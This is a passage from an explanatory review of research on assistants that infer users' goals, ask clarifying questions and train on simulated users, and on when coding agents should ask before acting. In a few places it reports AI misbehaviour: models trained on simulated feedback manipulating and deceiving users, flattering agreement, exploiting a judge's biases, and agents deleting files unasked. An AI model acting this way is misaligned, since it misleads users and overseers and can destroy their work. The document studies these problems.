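The comparison with imitation is somewhat uneven because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as its developers liked. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test an assistant trained with RLHF, because people can hardly judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The claim that assistance games avoid the faults of RLHF therefore rests on theory. Every participant also worked from a fixed blueprint, whereas someone designing her own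 house may decide on the roof only after seeing the walls.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to turn a conversation with a language model into an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden goal would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats. Another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests the program must pass.

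An assistant that is not told the goal would have a reason to ask questions, as it would under Chen and colleagues' proposal to add up reward over the whole job. It would also gain less by deceiving the user, since the judge would know the real task. But this only works if the judge can recognise a bad solution that fooled the user.

The building assistant tracks goals by giving a probability for each kind of block in each cell. This method does not carry over easily to requests made in words, because there is no comparable grid for everything a person might ask. Language models also cannot yet be relied on to notice their own uncertainty. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant. The models often failed to do so appropriately,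 even in this simple task. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more questions as their beliefs became more spread out, but the signal was too weak to trigger a question reliably.

No published work up to September 2026 appears to have trained a language model in the full game that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, although chat assistants trained on simulated users share some of its parts. The closest attempt does without training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a conversational assistance game and argue that existing methods for solving such games cannot handle goals and messages in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to write down a few guesses about what the user wants and to score how well each fits the conversation.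 It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks only if

expected reward after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected value of acting now.

Suppose the system scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question that would settle the matter. Asking then scores 0.9. If the system's best guess is 60% likely to be correct, acting on it scores 0.6 on average, so the system asks. If the guess is 95% likely to be correct, the system acts.

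Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated household, where an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, because a correction can supply the same information as the user's reply to a question. The reasoning models in this test asked very few questions when they had more time to think, and seem to have spent that time polishing their answers.

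REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the household test it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. All the users were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real people is an important next step.

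## Chat assistants trained on simulated users

The building assistant had to infer the goal from the builder's actions because the two could not talk. A chat assistant can ask, and it often needs to, since people leave out details to save typing or because they don't yet know exactly what they want. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of questions, and the model asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones. It answered the rest as if it and the user already had enough common ground.

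### Why rating single answers teaches an assistant to guess

Wu and colleagues blame RLHF, which scores each answer separately. In one of their examples, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words such as "the", neither of which she requested. Another reply asks how she wants the text split. A language model judging helpfulness rated the program, which looked more complete, above the question. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code.

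Over many requests, this kind of correctness score favours guessing over asking, because some guesses are right and asking a question never scores. Chen and colleagues proposed a reward for the whole job, which can favour asking instead.

Guessing does little harm if the user can repair a wrong guess with her next message. The evidence suggests that this often fails.

### When a request arrives in pieces

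In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks with known solutions into a series of short messages. In one task, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the first message, the user asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight. The details follow one at a time, with the melting last. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours instead of five.

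GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, played the user. It was given all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the conversation and rephrased it. The assistant could attempt an answer at every turn, and the conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out.

Fifteen models did six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. All of them did worse when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once, with an average loss of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

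Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to separate ability from reliability. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. Models could still solve the tasks, but they often made an early assumption, proposed a full solution and kept building on it after new information contradicted it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their answers were a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

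Forgetting explains only part of the loss. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. When given the same list in a new conversation, it averaged 91%. The assistant had the same information in both cases, so the remaining difference must come from what was already in the conversation, including its own wrong answers.

The simulated user is harder to work with than most people in one respect, because it never reveals more than one detail per message. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when the researchers split a task into only two messages. In other respects the simulated user is easier, because it eventually supplies everything the assistant needs and rarely strays from the topic.

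Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The retest dates from February 2026, so it does not cover flagship models released since.

Conversation can also help a model. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build websites from a series of requests, found that some models, including GPT-4o, did better over several turns than with all the requests in one prompt, while others did worse. Working in steps makes each request simpler, but every model sometimes broke features it had built earlier.

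Training also seems able to reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models learned to wait while information was missing, then answer as if they had received the whole task at once. This removed most of the loss for five models on tests like Laban's. But waiting is enough only if the user eventually mentions everything that matters. If she doesn't know that a detail matters, the assistant has to raise it.

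### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM, the training method of Wu and colleagues, scores a reply by the conversations it leads to. For a reply m, the reward is

average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation),

where R scores a whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score.

The task score compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The length term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, weighted by λ. The judge is a language model that rates how engaging and interactive the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1.

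The continuations come from a user simulator. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a goal that the assistant could not see and told it to play a typical user, who starts out vague and sometimes makes mistakes. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so they stopped after a few exchanges and found that two were a good compromise. In the text file example, the question earned a clearly higher reward than the program.

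The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is relative to these low starting points. Its 46% gain in interactivity is less informative, because the reward already included a score for interactivity.

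The user study is better evidence. In it, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished in 10.4% less time. People took longest with the model that was merely told to ask questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

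CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions. On the test with ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, far more often than GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90% for the original model and 96% for GPT-4o.

The reward may contribute to this. Suppose a request is clear, so the assistant will succeed 95% of the time whether or not it asks a question. If the length penalty is 0.2 without a question and 0.3 with one, answering directly earns 0.75 and asking earns 0.65. If the judge gives the more interactive conversation an extra 0.2, asking earns 0.85, more than answering directly. The next section discusses when a question is worth asking, which is a bigger issue for coding agents.

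### Simulated users who sound like assistants

The quality of an assistant trained this way depends on how well the simulator imitates people. Most researchers instruct a chat model to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models are badly suited to this role because they are trained to write complete, orderly and helpful text. Real users write short and sometimes confusing messages, reveal what they want gradually and leave when they have had enough, whereas chat models playing users rarely end a conversation. The researchers also found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

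Naous and colleagues therefore trained "user language models" on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people from 192 countries. Removing near-duplicates left about 384,000 conversations. A language model summarised each user's general goal without the details. The user model then learned to predict, from this goal and the conversation so far, what the person wrote next and when they stopped.

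UserLM-8b, the larger of the two models, varied its opening messages about as much as real people do. On a measure of how many different words the messages used, it scored 94.6%, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. Models that started as plain text predictors simulated users better than models that had already been trained as assistants.

An assistant's score also depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Because UserLM-8b also matches real messages more closely, the drop suggests that role-played users make assistants look better than they are. The drop alone does not prove that UserLM-8b is more realistic, since a simulator that left out necessary details would also lower the score.

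### The same assistant trained with different users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this difference matters for training. They trained several copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, each with a different simulated user but the same judges, scoring rules and learning method.

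All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three role-played users with increasing realism. The simplest followed the instructions that Wu and colleagues had written for CollabLLM. The second began with a real user's opening message and made up the rest. The third added a random personality, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos. Suh and colleagues made the fourth by fine-tuning the model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

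In training, the assistant and the simulated user talked for up to five turns each. Two language models then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. These models were given the user's goal, but the assistant was not. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good answer. Three language models not used in training checked the answers.

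| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real opening message and random personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. A tie counted as half a win.

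The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player, and both margins were statistically significant. People described the simulator-trained assistant's writing as more personal and natural, but some found it too long.

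Suh and colleagues attribute the result to how predictable the role-players are. They cooperate, express themselves clearly and react in much the same way each time, so the assistant practises only a narrow range of conversations. A version of cross-play, in which each assistant is tested with both simulated users, shows the same partner mismatch as in the cooking game. With the simplest role-player as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Testing the first assistant only with its training partner would have shown a large improvement that people did not notice.

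The gap can also grow during a conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it and the one trained with a role-player both did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with the role-player declined faster. Each unfamiliar message probably led it to give a poorer reply, which then took the conversation further from those it was trained on.

A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Replacing the best role-player with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters made no significant difference. A stronger chat model writes more fluently, but not more like a real user. Among fine-tuned simulators, the 7-billion-parameter version produced an assistant that met 60.7% of the checklist items, rising to 61.5% with the 14-billion version and 64.8% with the 32-billion version.

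### How far the result goes

The people in the study compared only the assistants trained with the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Besides being fine-tuned, that simulator began with real opening messages. On WildBench, real openings and random personalities accounted for about half the difference in checklist scores. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant still won 58.5% of direct comparisons with the best role-player's, but no human study has confirmed this smaller lead.

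The result also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a role-played user to train an assistant that people preferred. Several differences between the studies could explain this. CollabLLM had a larger assistant, reference solutions to score against and a reward that took into account the turns after each reply. Its participants also worked with one assistant throughout and rated the result, while those in the later study picked the better of two replies at every turn. Picking between replies is itself a way of rating single answers, and it may penalise an assistant that asks a useful question when the other offers a draft.

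Another comparison casts doubt on how much the whole-conversation reward contributes. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant without any simulator. It was given the start of real WildChat conversations, wrote the next reply and was scored on that reply alone. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-player and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3% wins). WildBench favours this method because it also tests only the next reply. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with all five simulated users, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice with real people's messages, however the reward is calculated.

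All the assistants were small. The human study used the 3-billion-parameter version, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version gave the same ranking on WildBench. Flagship assistants are much larger and may already handle messages that a small model misinterprets. The tests with split tasks suggest that size alone is not enough, since the strongest models lost about as much performance as the weak ones, but they do not show that a better simulator would help. The conversations were also all in English and came from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. However, the result held when a simulator trained on different conversations, mostly with newer models, played the user.

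A simulator can also become less realistic as training proceeds. It learned how people respond to ChatGPT, but the assistant changes during training and may steer conversations into situations that the data doesn't contain. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation from a longer stretch of a real one, or periodically collecting new conversations with the updated assistant. Short simulations limit the simulator's errors, but they also give the assistant less reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later.

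### A simulated user who gives the grades

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) removed the separate judge. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply, with a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a judgment of whether the assistant followed instructions. The assistant is trained to raise the average rating.

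Real users seldom say what they think of a reply. Of the roughly 239,000 user turns the researchers labelled, 14% contained criticism and 1% contained praise. So the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer users' thoughts and ratings from each conversation, and they trained the simulator on these guesses.

A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of the WildBench checklist items, up from 28.8% before training. Training it with the same simulator but ratings from a separate judge brought it to 41.1% and took more than twice as much computation.

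The study gives weaker support to the earlier finding about role-players. With a separate judge, the assistant trained with a role-played user scored 39.8% and the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages scored 40.6%, a difference of 0.8 points. For an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had found a difference of about five points between a role-player given a real opening message and their fine-tuned simulator. The later study used smaller simulators and scored each turn, which may explain some of the discrepancy. It did not test the assistants with people.

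### Pleasing the user or helping her

An assistant trained to satisfy a simulated user may learn to agree with the user instead of helping. Suh and colleagues cite work in which language models optimised for simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive those users. They also warn that an assistant can learn to exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, so they used different judges for training and testing.

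The results so far are mixed. In the CollabLLM study, a participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained model asked questions that made people think, and it also did better on maths and code, where agreeing with the user doesn't raise the score. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the better assistant improved in clarity, detail and neutrality, and people liked it more, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not improve significantly. None of these studies appears to have tested directly whether training made the assistants more likely to accept a user's mistakes.

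The risk depends on who scores the assistant and what information they have. CollabLLM's task score comes from a reference solution, so a flattering wrong answer gains little from it. The judges in the experiment by Suh and colleagues have the user's goal but no solution to compare with. The risk is greatest with the simulator that grades its own assistant. Its ratings correlate with those of real users at only about 0.4, and its designers limited its private thoughts to faults that a user could notice. This limit makes the simulated user more realistic, but it also means that an error the user could not detect does not lower the assistant's score.

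## Coding agents: act on a short instruction or ask first

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands, often for many steps before its user looks at the result. Misreading a request can therefore do more harm than a poor reply in a chat. Suppose a programmer types "clean up the tests" (tests are small programs that check whether her main program works). She may want the agent to tidy their layout and names, repair the ones that fail, or delete files left over from old test runs. If the agent tidies when she wanted repairs, it wastes a few minutes, but she may lose work if it deletes files when she wanted tidier code.

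### Inferring the goal from words and actions

Bayes' rule can be used to infer a goal from words as well as from actions:

P(goal | utterance) is proportional to P(utterance | goal) × P(goal).

The term P(utterance | goal), the chance that someone with that goal would choose those words, separates a sensible reading from a literal one. "Clean up" could literally mean deleting files, but someone who wanted files deleted would more often say "delete".

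The table works through the example with made-up numbers. It assumes that the programmer opened the log of failed tests just before she typed her request.

| Goal | Before any evidence | Chance of these words | After the words | Chance of opening the log | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the tests | 50% | 40% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| Repair failing tests | 30% | 10% | 12% | 90% | 55% |
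| Delete leftover files | 20% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 4% |

In the first row, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The products for the three goals add up to 0.25, so tidying has a probability of 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% based on the words alone. When the agent also considers the log, repair becomes the most likely goal.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, a system that reasons this way. For each goal a user might have, a language model estimates how likely she would be to say what she said if she had that goal. A second component compares her actions with the plans that would suit each goal. CLIPS combines the two into a probability for each goal and uses these probabilities to fill in vague or incomplete commands.

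The researchers tested CLIPS in a grid of locked doors and keys and in VirtualHome, a simulated household. CLIPS identified goals much more accurately, and helped more efficiently, than a system that took instructions literally, one that relied only on actions, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text. Its inferences also correlated strongly with human raters' judgements.

A grid with a few doors has only a few possible goals, but nobody can list everything a programmer might want from a code repository. An agent has to think of an interpretation of the instruction before it can assign that interpretation a probability. If it never considers that the instruction might concern the leftover files, no evidence will lead it to favour that interpretation. REVOIR has the same weakness because it relies on a language model's guesses about what the user wants.

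### When a question is worth its cost

REVOIR's comparison between asking and acting also shows how confident a coding agent should be before it acts. Suppose a right guess is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong one is worth −10, and a question that settles the matter costs her 1 point in time and attention. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, then

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

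value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9.

At 70% confidence, acting is worth 4 points and asking is worth 9. Acting is better only above 95% confidence. In the log example, where the best guess has a probability of 55%, acting is worth 1 point.

More generally, if a right guess gains G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs c, the agent should act when

p > 1 − c / (G + L).

How confident the agent should be before acting without asking depends on the situation. If a wrong guess would destroy work and lose 100 points, the agent should act only if it is more than 99% confident. If the user has gone into a meeting and the agent would be idle until she returned, asking might lose 5 points, and the threshold would fall to 75%.

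In the formula, a wrong guess is final, but programmers can usually reverse a change to code. Suppose the user notices the mistake and corrects the agent, so she still gets what she wanted but loses 2 points. Acting is then worth 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p, which is better than asking when p is above 50%. An agent could then reasonably start tidying without asking, but still ask before it deletes anything.

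This works only if the user notices the mistake and the agent gives up its first guess. The models that Laban and colleagues tested with split tasks often kept building on their first guesses. The agent also needs to know how likely it is to be right. If it is 96% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will act and score 4 points on average, when asking would have scored 9.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

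The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example close to the one above, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This fits the arithmetic, because a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. OpenAI lets the model judge how sure it should be before it acts.

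The document ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Guidelines also set defaults for requests that leave something open, such as whether a user who asks for code wants an explanation with it. OpenAI considers it impractical for the model to work out every such answer from general principles, and thinks doing so would make its behaviour less predictable. A default can work as a convention, because a user who has learned it can leave the detail out and expect the model to fill it in as usual.

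OpenAI has revised the document several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update added principles for agents. Under these principles, an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer actions it can reverse. The August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a programmer asks it to fix something that isn't broken.

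In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. For code, Anthropic distinguishes the immediate request from the goal behind it. A user who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds but need not fix them. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask.

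The two companies want much the same behaviour here, but they use their documents differently. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, which uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes people as the Spec's main audience. Staff use the Spec as a shared target for training and evaluation, though no single training method covers everything in it. It is usually written to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models.

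OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as described. Training can lag behind the text or conflict with it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation, as the horse Clever Hans did when his questioner did not know the answer.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios for the document's rules to track these gaps. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, although part of the improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules. The set has a few examples for each of many rules, so it is better for finding rules that a model breaks than for measuring whether an agent asks at the right points in a long job.

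### How often an agent asks and how often people interrupt

Usage data give a better idea of what happens in long jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Each session consists of turns, and a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

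In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's questions were more frequent than interruptions by people, and rose faster as tasks became more complex.

People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
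| Sessions in which the agent acts without approval for each step | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

The two trends are compatible, because a new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervised it. Since the product asks for approval by default, some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

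Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, with these as the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
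| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request like "clean up the tests". Far more often, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which users may not have thought about when they wrote the request. In nearly a third of their interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. The agent could have learned some of this earlier by asking a well-timed question, though users may not have realised it mattered until they saw the agent go wrong.

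Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve more steps, so an agent that asked at random moments might show a similar rise. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers. To tell whether the questions were worth asking, researchers would need to know what the agent would have done without an answer and how often it would have been wrong.

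The company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and recommends that other developers do the same. The data cannot show how much this training contributed, because they include no comparison with a model that lacked it.

### What the user knows

A short instruction can contain a lot of information if the person writing it knows the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

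Claude used the transcript to rate each user's expertise at the task, which did not depend mainly on programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when the script gets an unusual case wrong.

| | Novice | Higher levels of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per prompt | about 5 | 12 (expert) |
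| Agent's output per prompt | about 600 words | 3,200 words (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved her goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. The success figures are based on comparisons between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of user. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Working in software mattered less. Among sessions that changed code, 34% were verified successes for people in software-related occupations, compared with 29% for everyone else.

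These results do not show that expertise caused the success. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons may make the user look less expert, so the rating is not fully independent of the result.

If the link is real, it complicates the decision about when to ask. A novice's request leaves more open, which makes a question more valuable, but she may not know the answer. If the agent is still wrong 10% of the time after her reply, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7 points instead of 9, and acting becomes the better choice above 85% confidence. An agent could avoid some of this loss by asking about things she can judge. She may have no opinion on whether to replace a faulty test or repair it, but she can say what the program should do when a customer enters no address.

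### An assistant that stops where the user has a choice

Questions interrupt the user, and an agent that acts on a guess may leave her with a lot to undo. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues tried a third option, in which the assistant writes only what is obvious and then stops. They studied code completion, where the assistant suggests the next piece of a program and the programmer accepts it or types something else.

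Like AvE, their method aims to increase the person's empowerment, or influence over what happens next. For someone writing code, Ellis and colleagues define it as

I(her next token; the later text | the text so far),

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This quantity can never be larger than the uncertainty about her next token. If anybody could predict what she will type, then typing it gives her almost no influence over the program, so the assistant may as well do it for her.

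A language model serves as the predictor. For each training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η,

which means that the whole continuation must have a probability above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the limit is 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 50%, the running product is 95%, 90%, 81% and 41%, so the continuation ends after the third. The assistant then learns to write this continuation and stop. It needs no ratings and no guess at the programmer's goal.

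The bound means that predictable text gives the programmer little influence, but it doesn't guarantee her much influence when the text is unpredictable. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, so an assistant trained this way may stop where there is nothing important to decide.

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming-competition problems. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, generated the solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulation. In tests on 554 new problems, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the best alternative. The method also produced the highest success rate when a different, larger model played the programmer.

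Another of the measures used in the simulation puts a price on the programmer's effort. A wrong program scores 0 and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A correct program that required her to read 1,000 suggested tokens and write 200 herself would score 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. An assistant that gives her many long suggestions loses points even if she ends up with a working program. The empowerment method beat the alternatives on this measure too.

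Eighteen people then each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained, limited to 20 tokens |
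|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for the trained assistant corresponds to 14 of 18 people and is statistically significant (p = .015, which matches a one-sided test), but the difference in relevance is not significant. People seem to have liked the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less: it made 38% fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long.

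Some of the trained assistant's other advantages are smaller than they look. People accepted a larger share of its suggestions but saw fewer of them, so they accepted only about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, but its suggestions were shorter, so there was less to delete.

The comparison also does not show how much the empowerment objective itself contributed, because participants never tried the models trained to write continuations of fixed or random length, which were among the alternatives tested in simulation. The study used η = 4, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as 6%, so this assistant was much less strict about what counts as obvious than the one with a limit of 80%. The reported results cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more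 problems.

Ellis and colleagues tested only programming-competition problems and note that ordinary code may need a better predictor. They expect the idea to extend to agents that take predictable actions on the user's behalf. That would require an extra safeguard, because a predictable action can still be hard to undo. For example, an agent might correctly expect that a programmer would delete a folder of old test files, and delete it for her just before she remembers that she needs one of them.

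### When both partners are agents

A coding agent may also have to work with other agents. *CooperBench* contains 652 tasks, each giving two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. A task counts as solved only if their changes fit together and pass the tests for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of the tasks, about half as many as a single agent adding both features.

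In the cooking game, agents did well with copies of themselves because they had learned the same conventions. Two coding agents based on the same language model lack this advantage if their training never rewarded them for working as a pair. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. This reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

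Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 52% of runs without a first-turn plan. The runs that avoided conflicts also had a lower ratio of questions to plans. Agents that are already confused probably ask more questions, so this is not an argument against asking. Some questions also went unanswered, and both agents carried on with their own assumptions.

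The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the cause. In 42%, an agent had information about what its partner was doing but did not use it. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26%, communication broke down.

*CooperBench* attributes the loss to poor coordination, but the single agent also had an easier job, because it could see all the changes while each member of a pair saw only half. The paper contrasts the result with human teams, which usually benefit from extra members, but did not test any on these tasks. Two programmers who could not see each other's code might also do worse than one who wrote both features.

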